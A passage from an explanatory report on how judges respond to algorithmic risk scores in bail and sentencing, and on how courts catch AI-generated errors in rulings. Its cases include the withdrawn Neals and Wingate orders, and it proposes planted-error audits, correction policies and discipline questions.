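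Call people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond "safe". Random assignment means that the share of safe people is about the same in both groups. In each group, they either got a signature bond or got cash bail unnecessarily:

safe people = safe people given signature bonds + safe people given cash bail

If the first part goes up by one percentage point when the judge sees the score, the second part must go down by one point, since the total is the same. The first part is visible in the records.

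The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper allow a rough version of the calculation. Without the score, 211 of the 943 defendants got signature bonds and committed new crimes, and 494 got signature bonds and did not. With the score, the figures were 202 and 503 out of 948. Signature bonds followed by new crimes, the first kind of error, fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Signature bonds with no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points from an unknown level. The two errors together fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and a more refined method, and also found no significant change overall or within groups defined by race or gender.

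This is weaker evidence against the score than it sounds. If the score only moved the judge toward the recommendation, it changed about 6% of decisions, so it could have changed the error rate by at most about six percentage points. By the rough calculation, this sample was too small to reliably detect even a change that large, so the score might have improved or worsened most of the decisions it changed.

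### The score without the judge

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the score alone, but the researchers knew the recommendation in every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. Only cases where the judge and the recommendation disagreed matter for comparing them. In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge ordered a signature bond, so the defendant's later behavior shows which was right. In another 89, the judge imposed cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond, so the outcome under the recommendation is unknown. The researchers calculated a range of results using the best and worst assumptions about such cases.

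Even with that uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. There was no significant difference in how often people who were released went on to commit a crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

Whether the judge is better overall depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge is preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the trial data don't show which is better. Many people would fall below it because they would consider the new crime worse.

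### The full results

The county received the full results in January 2024, before the 2025 article on the interim data. The summary of *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. An increase in cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

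These shifts had no visible consequences. In the cases with the score, 28% of defendants committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the cases without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a lighter bail condition but not on a stricter one. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime, however closely judges followed it. An auditor who looked only at crime figures might wrongly conclude that the judges had ignored the score.

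### Kentucky, where the effect faded

Before the Dane County trial, most evidence came from comparing courts before and after they adopted a score. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson found virtually no existing evidence on how the tools affected jailing, crime or racial disparities. She studied Kentucky, which had made pretrial risk assessment mandatory.

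The Intercept (2020) reports that in the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger rise for people with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Risk tools nevertheless stayed in use. By 2024, Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey all used the PSA statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

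A before-and-after comparison can't separate the score's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. MDRC, a research organization, evaluated a reform in which one court system introduced the PSA. After the reform, more defendants went free before trial, with no evidence of more missed court dates or new charges. But most of the change happened at a step in the process before the PSA report was ready, so the report could have had only a small effect.

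Results also vary widely between places. An opinion article in The Hill notes that pretrial detention fell sharply in New Jersey after reforms that included a risk score, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey had almost abolished cash bail at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the score alone. A review of 22 observational studies, summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found somewhat less incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

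### Two studies of sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives its judges a risk score at sentencing and recommends alternatives to prison, such as probation, for low-risk offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) finds that judges responded to the scores. The 2019 version reports longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. These changes did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety.

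Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures toward leniency, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. The recommendations' influence declined over time, as in Kentucky. This is some reassurance, because automation bias would normally lead people to rely more on a tool as it became familiar. Judges could still come to rely more on a tool they found more useful.

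A later Tulane University study examined over 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by almost a month on average. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, because longer sentences for high-risk offenders can offset shorter ones for low-risk offenders, leaving the total unchanged.

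Yi-Jen Ho, the Tulane study's lead author, also reports that when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71% if the judge incarcerated them instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. The comparison doesn't establish this, though it may be true, since prison can make people more likely to offend. The judges chose whom to imprison and may have correctly noticed that these people were riskier than their scores suggested, in which case the same figures would show that the overrides were well informed.

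The racial disparity in judges' decisions is harder to defend. When the tool recommended an alternative, judges denied it to Black defendants more often than to similar White defendants. Black defendants were 6% less likely to get probation, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Judges could in principle have had good reasons that the data don't record, but an auditor should ask them to state those reasons.

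### Judges whose overrides help

Averages conceal large differences between judges. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied widely in how much they used risk assessment and disagreed about its value. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined which judges improve on a score when they override it. The 62 judges in the study received bail cases at random, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain differences in how their defendants behaved.

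Some judges' decisions turned out better than the algorithm's recommendations, and others' turned out worse. To find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and whether the defendant lived in another state. They then trained a model to predict each group's decisions. Adding these facts improved the model's predictions for the judges who did better than the algorithm, but worsened them for the other judges.

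The successful judges were much less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the successful judges seem to have known which facts mattered. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 62 judges.

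A court could use the same approach to give judges feedback on their own overrides, but a judge with 20 overrides a year would need several years of data for the results to be meaningful.

### How the design of a pilot affects the result

In Dane County, the judge saw a score in about half of the cases. A court that adopts a score permanently would show it in every case, and judges may respond to it differently then. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways this could happen. Judges may follow a score more if they see it more often, because they prefer to decide all their cases in the same way. They may follow it less if it labels too many people high-risk, because they can act on only so many warnings. They may also follow it less after seeing it make mistakes.

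An invented example illustrates the first effect. Suppose a score calls for cash bail in 30 of every 100 cases in which the judge would otherwise order a signature bond, and agrees with the judge in the rest. Judges follow the score in 30% of disagreements if they see it in half of their cases, and in 50% if they see it in every case. A pilot that randomizes individual cases would find that the score raises cash bail by nine percentage points (0.30 × 30), but the rise after full adoption would be 15 points (0.50 × 30). If judges instead tire of high-risk warnings, the pilot would overstate the effect.

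Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data by simulating several judges in place of one. Changing how the scored cases were spread across judges altered the scores' estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Because the simulations rely on assumed behavior, they show that a pilot's result could be badly wrong but don't establish that Dane County's was. Imai and colleagues had tested whether seeing a score in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but kept the share with scores the same, so it couldn't detect whether changing that share would affect decisions.

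Their proposed remedy is to randomize judges as well as cases. Some judges would see the score in every case, some in none, and others in only some of their cases. This needs many judges, because with only two, a court couldn't tell the effect of the score from the difference between a strict judge and a lenient one. A small court could instead vary each judge's share of scored cases from month to month, although a judge's trust or distrust of the score might carry over from one month to the next.

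A pilot should also report how often the tool flagged people as high-risk and how many of its mistakes the judges learned about, since both could affect how much judges rely on the tool. Given what happened in Kentucky and Virginia, the pilot should run for years, or at least repeat its measurements after a year or two.

### Whether deference is a harm

More deference to risk scores would improve decisions if judges' overrides make them worse, although much of the legal debate treats deference as a danger in itself. The best evidence that more deference could help is a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning algorithm the researchers built themselves. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk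 people accused of something minor and detaining low-risk people accused of something serious. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

The law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the researchers could fairly treat poor predictions as mistakes. Judges who sentence offenders must also consider what punishment is deserved, and may think a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old even though young people reoffend more. Counting leniency toward the 19-year-old as an error would assume that preventing crime is the only purpose of sentencing. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following Virginia's recommendations strictly would have meant shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending, and statistics can't show whether that would be better.

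Judges also have information that the score leaves out, and the successful judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study appear to have used it well. In Dane County, judges would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often if they had always followed the score. Kleinberg's algorithm was much more sophisticated than the PSA, so its results are weak evidence about the benefits of deferring to the simpler scores that most courts use.

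Still, the fact that judges weigh other things does not justify every override. It does not justify jailing someone because of an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct, or giving Black defendants fewer alternatives to prison. Defending overrides on these grounds requires evidence from the cases in which judges departed from the score.

A court should require judges to give a short reason for each decision, whether or not they follow the score, and check which reasons are associated with good outcomes. It should not aim for a particular agreement rate. If judges must explain only their overrides, following the score becomes easier on a busy day, so the rule encourages deference.

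### Using these methods on drafting tools

For an auditor of drafting tools, the most useful part of the Dane County design is that some recommendations were hidden from the judge. In a pilot, a court could have a tool draft a ruling on every motion but show the judge the draft in only a randomly chosen half. If judges reach the same outcome as 85% of the drafts they don't see and 91% of those they do, showing the drafts raised agreement by six percentage points. The court can measure this effect without knowing which rulings are right. The method works for outcomes, such as granting or denying a motion, but not for reasons, because a judge may copy a draft's reasons even when she would have reached the same outcome without it.

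The modest effects of risk scores are a poor guide to how large those six points would really be. Ignoring a score adds no work, because the judge still has to make the same decision and can do so in seconds, whereas rejecting a draft may mean an afternoon of writing. A draft also contains arguments, and in the laboratory people were more likely to give up a right answer when the tool's sources seemed convincing. Judges could therefore defer to drafts much more than to scores, and this deference may not fade with time.

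The part of the method that tests whether decisions improved can't be used for rulings on motions, because no later event shows whether a judge should have granted one. Using reversals on appeal as the measure also leaves outcomes missing, because higher courts review only the rulings that someone appeals. The figures omit mistakes that a party never notices or can't afford to appeal.

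## Withdrawn rulings and planted errors: are AI mistakes caught and corrected?

Several people can catch a mistake in an AI draft. A clerk may notice it while checking the draft, or the judge may before signing. After release, a party may notice it and an appeal court may overturn the ruling. The court can also publish a correction, which warns anyone who has already relied on the ruling. Four challenged rulings from the United States and Canada are documented well enough to follow through these stages. In each, a party pointed out the problem after the court had released the ruling.

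### Two federal rulings withdrawn in July 2025

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. On July 22, the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in his opinion. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion cited three earlier cases as if the courts had let them go ahead, when the courts had dismissed them. It also attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and it attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made.

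Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In an October letter to the federal courts' Administrative Office, Neals (2025) explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. His chambers banned this, but he had told staff so only orally. The court had then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checking.

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal trial court in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the order's errors in a letter to the judge. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the statute, made factual claims the record didn't support, and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

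Both sides noticed the errors, according to the Magnolia Tribune, and the state's lawyers asked for a correction two days later after consulting the plaintiffs. Wingate replaced the order on July 23. On August 1 he called the errors "clerical" and refused to explain them. In October, after Grassley had asked for an explanation, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public filings, and that the court had released an early draft that had not gone through the usual review.

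If both accounts are right, neither case shows how well clerks and judges catch AI mistakes, because the courts released the drafts before anyone had properly reviewed them. An auditor should therefore test whether a court's filing system accepts an order without a record that a judge approved it. Grassley had asked both judges to describe their own review of the orders, but neither said whether he had read the draft himself.

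The judges' remedies fit these failures only partly. Neals replaced his oral ban on AI with a written one and tightened his review process. A written ban is clearer, but it doesn't help anyone find AI text that staff use anyway. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI for first drafts of orders, told Bloomberg Law that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with these tools and may assume they can continue. She favors clear rules and training over a ban.

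Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printouts would expose an invented precedent, but not the errors on Grassley's list, which concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. The second clerk might have caught those, but only by comparing the draft with the case file.

### Slower corrections in Georgia and Quebec

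In Georgia, the mistakes seem to have come from a lawyer. A husband got a divorce in 2022 after giving notice by publication instead of having the papers delivered to his wife. In October 2023, she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist.

The husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, appeared to have written the order. A clerk who checked the order against that filing would have found the same citations, so only a search of a legal database would have revealed the problem.

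The wife pointed out the invented cases when she applied for permission to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia granted permission on July 18, 2024, in *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), but the order citing them stood for almost another year. On June 30, 2025, Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the court in *Shahid v. Esaam*, set that order aside and required a new hearing. The court also fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum, because 11 of the 15 citations in her appeal brief were invented or irrelevant. It suspected that AI had written the brief, but made no finding about who or what had put the two cases into the order.

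The wife had no transcript of the original hearing. Georgia's appeal courts normally presume in that situation that the trial court handled the evidence properly, but she overcame the presumption by showing that the cases cited in the order didn't exist. Her argument would have been harder to make if the order had misdescribed real cases.

The Quebec case is unresolved. *Where's the source for this?*, in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine National, reports that the defendants in a commercial fraud case are appealing a Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million. They allege that it cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that don't exist. The newspaper La Presse broke the story in March 2026. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, although Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, treats it as fact. Quebec's courts adopted guidelines for judges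 in September, months after the questions about this judgment arose, as CFJC Today notes.

| Ruling | Alleged or admitted errors | Who raised them | Time until the court acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | Misstated cases, false quotations | Defendants | 23 days after release | New opinion, same outcome |
| Wingate, Mississippi | Wrong parties, statute and evidence | Both sides noticed; the state filed the motion | 3 days after release | Replacement order |
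| Trial court, Georgia | Two invented cases | Wife | 347 days after permission to appeal | New hearing |
| Superior Court, Quebec | Invented cases (alleged) | Defendants | Appeal pending | None yet |

In the New Jersey case, the second opinion reached the same outcome as the first. The errors may not have affected the result, or the judge may have been reluctant to reverse a decision he had already announced. The public record can't show which. To find out, a court could ask a judge who had not seen the first opinion to decide the same motion.

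An appeal court may also uphold a ruling even if the judge did not write all of its text. Lee describes *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital*, in which a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not thought about the issues independently. Lee expects that a judgment written with AI help would probably fail this test. That seems too confident, because a losing party will rarely be able to prove how the judge produced the reasons, although an invented case would be some evidence.

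### Why the known cases give no error rate

These cases are on record because someone noticed a mistake and complained. To calculate an error rate, an auditor would also need the number of mistakes that nobody noticed and the number of rulings written with AI. Suppose lawyers have exposed five AI mistakes in a state's rulings. The total would be ten if lawyers expose half of all such mistakes and 500 if they expose one in a hundred, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the five known cases alone.

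The parties who complained also had unusually good reasons and means to check. All of them had lost, and most had lawyers working on high-stakes disputes. The same was true of the party that challenged a Quebec arbitration award, which a court annulled in April 2026. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the side that exposed the award's invented sources had just lost a claim worth millions. A tenant without a lawyer is much less likely to look up the cases in an eviction order, and a defendant in a default judgment isn't there to read the order.

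Parties also don't know when to look for such mistakes, because Quebec's guidelines don't require judges to disclose that they used AI. As Lee points out, finding them therefore depends on lawyers checking the citations themselves. A litigant who pays for this by the hour may reasonably decide against it.

Larger counts have the same weakness. Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, reports that courts noted faulty use of AI in 284 Canadian judgments, 37 of them in Quebec. The figure covers only misuse that a court noticed and wrote about, so a rise could reflect more misuse or more checking by judges.

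The federal courts don't have even this kind of count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew only anecdotally of cases in which judges had acted over suspected AI use in filings and did not track them nationally. Tracking would be worthwhile because auditors could use a list of known mistakes to decide which types to test for. To measure how often reviewers miss mistakes, auditors need drafts in which they already know where the mistakes are.

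### What a draft leaves out

The admitted errors in these rulings are all errors of commission, which are visible in the text, such as an invented case, a false quotation or the wrong party. A reader who doubts a sentence can check it against its source. Errors of omission, such as leaving out a precedent or a fact that hurts the winning side, can't be found this way because the ruling contains no sentence to check.

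In one version of this, the tool ignores decisions of the appeal court that binds the judge. A New York judge whom Williams cites considers this a major problem in AI-generated filings. If the draft relies instead on persuasive cases from elsewhere, the ruling may be wrong even though a citation check will confirm that every case exists and every quotation is correct.

As Williams argues, someone who reads only the draft would have to redo the research to find such gaps. A reviewer who also has the briefs can find some of them fairly easily by listing every argument and authority each side relied on and checking which ones the draft addresses. An experienced judge may also remember a leading case that the draft omits. Neither method helps when the parties and the judge have all overlooked the same precedent, and the checklist is of little use when one side has no lawyer.

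Auditors can also look for omissions using closed cases. Judge Rodriguez wrote a 130-page set of findings in the traditional way and released it, then had an AI tool draft findings from the public filings. He mainly wanted to compare the time, and told Bloomberg Law that a process that took ten months might have taken two. An auditor with two such versions could list every fact and authority that mattered in the judge's and count how many the AI draft leaves out. The judge may have missed something too, so a second lawyer should review what each version omits.

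### Whether reviewers correct an AI less

People who notice a mistake may still correct it only partway. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, education experts corrected scores less fully when they were labelled as an AI's rather than a person's, but only when the scores were too harsh. The remaining error was 22% larger for the AI. For example, if experts left a person's scores five points too low on average, they would leave an AI's about six points too low. The experts saw the algorithm as more capable and more responsible when it was harsh, and these beliefs statistically account for over half of the effect. This explanation is less certain than the effect because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the beliefs.

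The experiment's task differs from the work in a judge's chambers. The experts reviewed a single number that they could change, whereas a clerk has to find the one false sentence in a 20-page draft. Student work can also have an objective rating, which many legal questions lack. The result is most useful for designing a test in a court. It suggests planting mistakes that hurt each side, since reviewers may correct harsh and lenient errors differently. A court could also tell a random half of the reviewers that a clerk wrote the draft and explain the deception afterward.

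Research on legal work comes close to testing whether people catch mistakes planted in an AI draft, but does not quite do so. The law students who reviewed Los Angeles debt cases were looking for real defects in the plaintiffs' files. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in legal briefs, but they tested software rather than people.

John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students how often they checked AI citations. Those who had come across invented cases several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one. The researchers think students learn to check after a bad experience, but careful students may also find more fakes because they check more. The answers are self-reported, and students may overstate how careful they are.

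### How to run a planted-error test

A planted-error test, in which reviewers check AI drafts that contain known mistakes, needs an examiner from outside the chambers being tested. Before the test starts, the examiner should write down the method, including what counts as catching a mistake.

The examiner starts with closed cases that are typical of the court's work and past the deadline for appeal. The court's own tool drafts a ruling in each. Two lawyers then check the drafts thoroughly and fix the mistakes they find, because reviewers will otherwise come across errors that the examiner didn't plant. The lawyers will miss some, so the examiner should look into any unexpected objection before treating it as a false alarm.

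Next, the examiner plants the mistakes. The examiner can take several realistic types from the known cases but has to add omissions separately, because parties' complaints rarely reveal them.

| Planted mistake | Where it has occurred | Typical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong page number for a genuine quotation | Common in legal writing | Minor |
| Quotation that the cited case doesn't contain | Neals | Serious |
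| Real case with its outcome reversed | Neals | Critical |
| Declaration by someone who is not in the record | Wingate | Critical |
| Invented precedent | Georgia | Critical |
| Controlling precedent removed | AI-generated filings in New York | Critical |
| One side's argument removed | Possible in any summary | Serious or critical |

A minor mistake leaves the reader with a correct idea of the law and the facts. A serious mistake misstates or leaves out something that matters but could not change the outcome, and a critical one could change the outcome. The same type of mistake may be serious in one draft and critical in another, so two lawyers should independently grade each mistake before they know whether anyone caught it. Without grades, a reviewer who corrects ten page numbers but misses one reversed outcome would appear to be doing well.

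Each draft should contain at most one planted mistake, since a reviewer who finds one will search the rest more carefully. Many drafts should contain none, both to measure how often reviewers object to correct text and to keep mistakes rare enough that reviewers aren't on guard for them. This makes the test longer. If one draft in ten contains a mistake, a test with 40 mistakes requires 400 drafts.

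Clerks and judges should agree to the test in advance, but should not know which drafts contain mistakes, how many there are or what types to expect. They should have their usual research tools and their usual amount of time. The examiner should block access to the original ruling, because a reviewer who finds it online can spot the mistakes by comparing it with the draft. Scorers should not know who reviewed each draft.

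Reviewers can't be fully blinded if the test uses closed cases, because they know that nothing they approve will take effect. They will probably be more careful than usual, so the measured share of mistakes they catch is more likely to be too high than too low. Planting mistakes in live cases and removing them before the judge signs would be an unacceptable risk, though it could give a more natural result. Neals and Wingate both reported that their courts had released drafts by accident, and a planted mistake could get out in the same way.

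Several safeguards keep the planted mistakes out of real cases. The test drafts stay on a system with no connection to the court's filing system, and they carry invented case numbers that the filing system would reject. One person outside the chambers keeps the list of planted mistakes. Nobody may copy text out of the test system, because a clerk might reuse a well-written paragraph that contains a false precedent. When the test ends, the examiner shows the reviewers every planted mistake, accounts for every copy of the drafts, and deletes all but one sealed set, which is kept for anyone who wants to check the results.

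### Reading the result

Suppose the reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted mistakes, or 60%. With p as the share caught and n as the number planted, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/40) = 0.60 ± 0.15,

or roughly 45% to 75%. If the tool makes a mistake in 100 of 1,000 drafts and reviewers catch these at the same rate, between 25 and 55 would remain in signed orders. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many planted mistakes.

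The formula assumes that each catch is independent of the others. If four clerks reviewed all the drafts, and one checks everything while another checks almost nothing, the results depend heavily on who took part, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests. It is better to have many reviewers, with a few planted mistakes for each. The Superior Court of Québec had 22 volunteer judges in its AI pilot, so two planted mistakes per judge would have given 44.

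The overall figure also depends on which mistakes the examiner chose to plant. In this invented breakdown, reviewers are good at finding fake cases but poor at finding omissions.

| Type of mistake | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10 | 9 |
| Real case misrepresented | 10 | 7 |
| Fact or quotation not in the record | 10 | 6 |
| Missing precedent or argument | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |

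If half of the tool's actual mistakes are omissions and the rest are spread evenly over the other types, reviewers would catch about 47% of them, not 60%. A vendor could raise the score by planting more invented cases and fewer omissions, which is a good reason not to let vendors design the test. Ten mistakes per type are too few for precise rates, but the gap between nine caught and two caught is too large to attribute to chance.

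A court can use the same test to compare ways of reviewing, for example with and without Wingate's second clerk. If the first clerk catches 24 of 40 mistakes and the second also catches 60% of the remaining 16, about six get through. The second clerk will probably do worse than that, because the remaining mistakes are harder to find, and may also check less carefully, trusting the first clerk's work. If the second clerk catches only four, 12 get through, and the rule has raised the share caught from 60% to 70%. The court can then decide whether that improvement is worth a second clerk's time on every draft.

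### Correcting a ruling after release

Both federal judges removed their faulty rulings from public view. They wrote that they didn't want anyone, especially people without lawyers, to rely on a draft released by mistake. This concern is reasonable, but removing a ruling doesn't warn people who have already read it. The ABA Journal reports that lawyers in another securities case had cited Neals's opinion as authority and agreed to withdraw the citation only after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors.

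Removal also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. The public can still read both originals mainly because parties had attached them to their own filings. In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied that it did, quoting a footnote in which the court said it had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft and then withdrawn it. The footnote he quoted does not list the errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the replacement order in the Mississippi case as backdated. Wingate answered that the docket recorded the replacement and that no policy required him to mark the order as corrected.

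Courts could easily adopt a policy for withdrawn rulings. A correction notice should list each error, explain how it got into the ruling and state whether the outcome has changed. The withdrawn text should stay available, clearly marked as withdrawn on every page, unless it contains confidential material. The court should also search for later filings and rulings that cite it, and notify the people involved.

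One discovered mistake is also a reason to check earlier rulings, because an intern or clerk who used AI once may have used it before. Neither judge mentioned such a check in their letter. The court should check everything the person worked on, then a random sample of the chambers' other rulings. If six of 300 sampled rulings contained a false citation or quotation, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Unlike a list of complaints, the sample would include mistakes no party noticed. The check would still miss most omissions, and without usage logs the court couldn't tell which mistakes came from AI.

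### Whether to discipline judges

Lawyers who cite invented cases may be fined or have to explain themselves under oath. In a separate case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge demanded a sworn explanation from a lawyer whose brief cited authorities that didn't exist. Federal judges face much less pressure. Before the October letters, Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, said in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* that nobody could compel the two judges to explain themselves, and that they were unlikely to be disciplined if they refused.

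Grassley finds this double standard indefensible. In remarks published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he argued that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague, and that judges should be held to the same rule. Existing ethics rules may already allow that. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, pointed to judges' duty to work competently and diligently.

In November 2026, New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill under which a court order containing "fabricated legal authority" would amount to misconduct, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, then decide on any sanction. Judges could still use AI. Hinchey plans to push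 for the bill in the 2027 session.

The newspaper describes fabricated authority as statutes or case law that don't exist. By that definition, the bill would cover an order like Georgia's, even if a lawyer had supplied the false cases. It might not cover much of what went wrong in the two federal rulings that prompted calls for accountability, because Neals's opinion misdescribed real cases and Wingate's order referred to people who weren't in the record. Nor would it cover a ruling's failure to cite a relevant precedent. Judges might therefore concentrate on confirming that every cited case exists, which is the easiest check to automate, and spend less time on whether the cases support the ruling.

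A more general objection is that penalties may discourage disclosure. A judge who discovers an invented case in an old ruling can now correct it with only some embarrassment. If admitting the error could start a misconduct investigation, the judge may say nothing and hope nobody notices. Clerks may also become less willing to tell the judge that they used AI. We don't know how strong this effect would be, but secrecy is already a problem without the penalty, since Wingate gave no explanation until a senator asked for one.

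The commission could reduce the risk by treating a prompt and complete correction as a reason for leniency, and concealment as more serious than the original mistake. Results from planted-error tests should never be used in disciplinary proceedings, because the clerks and judges who most need testing would then have the most reason to refuse it.

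## A national field trial and usage logs: where judges' attention goes

A planted-error test measures how many mistakes reviewers catch in a draft, but not how much of the case the judge has read. A draft may report a witness's testimony accurately, yet a judge who read the whole transcript might have doubted the witness. Auditors therefore need to test attention separately.

Suppose a judge has 80 routine motions and 20 hard ones a month, and spends one hour on each routine motion and four on each hard one. A drafting tool halves the time for routine motions, which frees 40 hours. One judge spends those hours on the hard motions, raising the time on each from four hours to six. Another also lets the tool summarise the hard motions, spends only two hours on each, and uses the time saved to decide 160 more routine motions. Both still work 160 hours a month. The second judge looks far more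 productive, but spends a third as much time on each hard motion as the first.

For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* (2025), Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One feared that judges would rely on AI's account of the documents instead of reading them, and so miss things they would have found by chance while browsing, such as a paper that doesn't fit the story. Another said that some cases contain more material than anyone can absorb, and that AI could at least pick out what is relevant.

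### What happens when judges run short of time

Levy (2013), in *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource*, treats attention as something courts have to ration. New cases per judgeship in the American federal appeals courts rose from 73 in 1950 to about 330 in 2011. The courts coped by hearing oral argument less often, publishing fewer opinions and having staff attorneys prepare more of the rulings. Copus, in *Statistical Precedent*, reports that by 2017 they heard argument in fewer than 20% of cases.

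Levy treats judges' attention as a court's input, and corrected errors and clearer law as its outputs. A court gets more from its judges if they spend less time on appeals that are frivolous, raise familiar issues or have already had a proper review. Levy finds that the courts mostly follow this pattern. The main exception is appeals by people without lawyers, which usually get a brief review even though their claims come from every area of law. By the same standard, a tool that cuts the time judges spend reading a case does no harm if the case needed little reading.

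Courts can't be sure which cases those are, so Levy proposes a test. A court would randomly select some appeals that normally get the short treatment and give them oral argument and full discussion among the judges. If it reversed these appeals as often as those that always get argument, it would have been neglecting appeals that needed attention.

A shortage of time can also change who wins. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US attorney general ordered faster handling of deportation cases, and tens of thousands of appeals from the immigration agency reached the federal courts. Most went to two appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, because of where the immigrants lived. Each court's total caseload rose by 40%. In an early draft of *Measuring Judicial Discretion*, Huang (2007) examined what happened in those courts to unrelated civil appeals, on subjects from banking to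 copyright. These appeals came from the federal trial courts, which the immigration cases had bypassed, so the surge should not have changed the quality of the civil appeals.

Huang compared the two courts with the other federal appeals courts:

effect = (change in the two flooded courts) − (change in the other courts)

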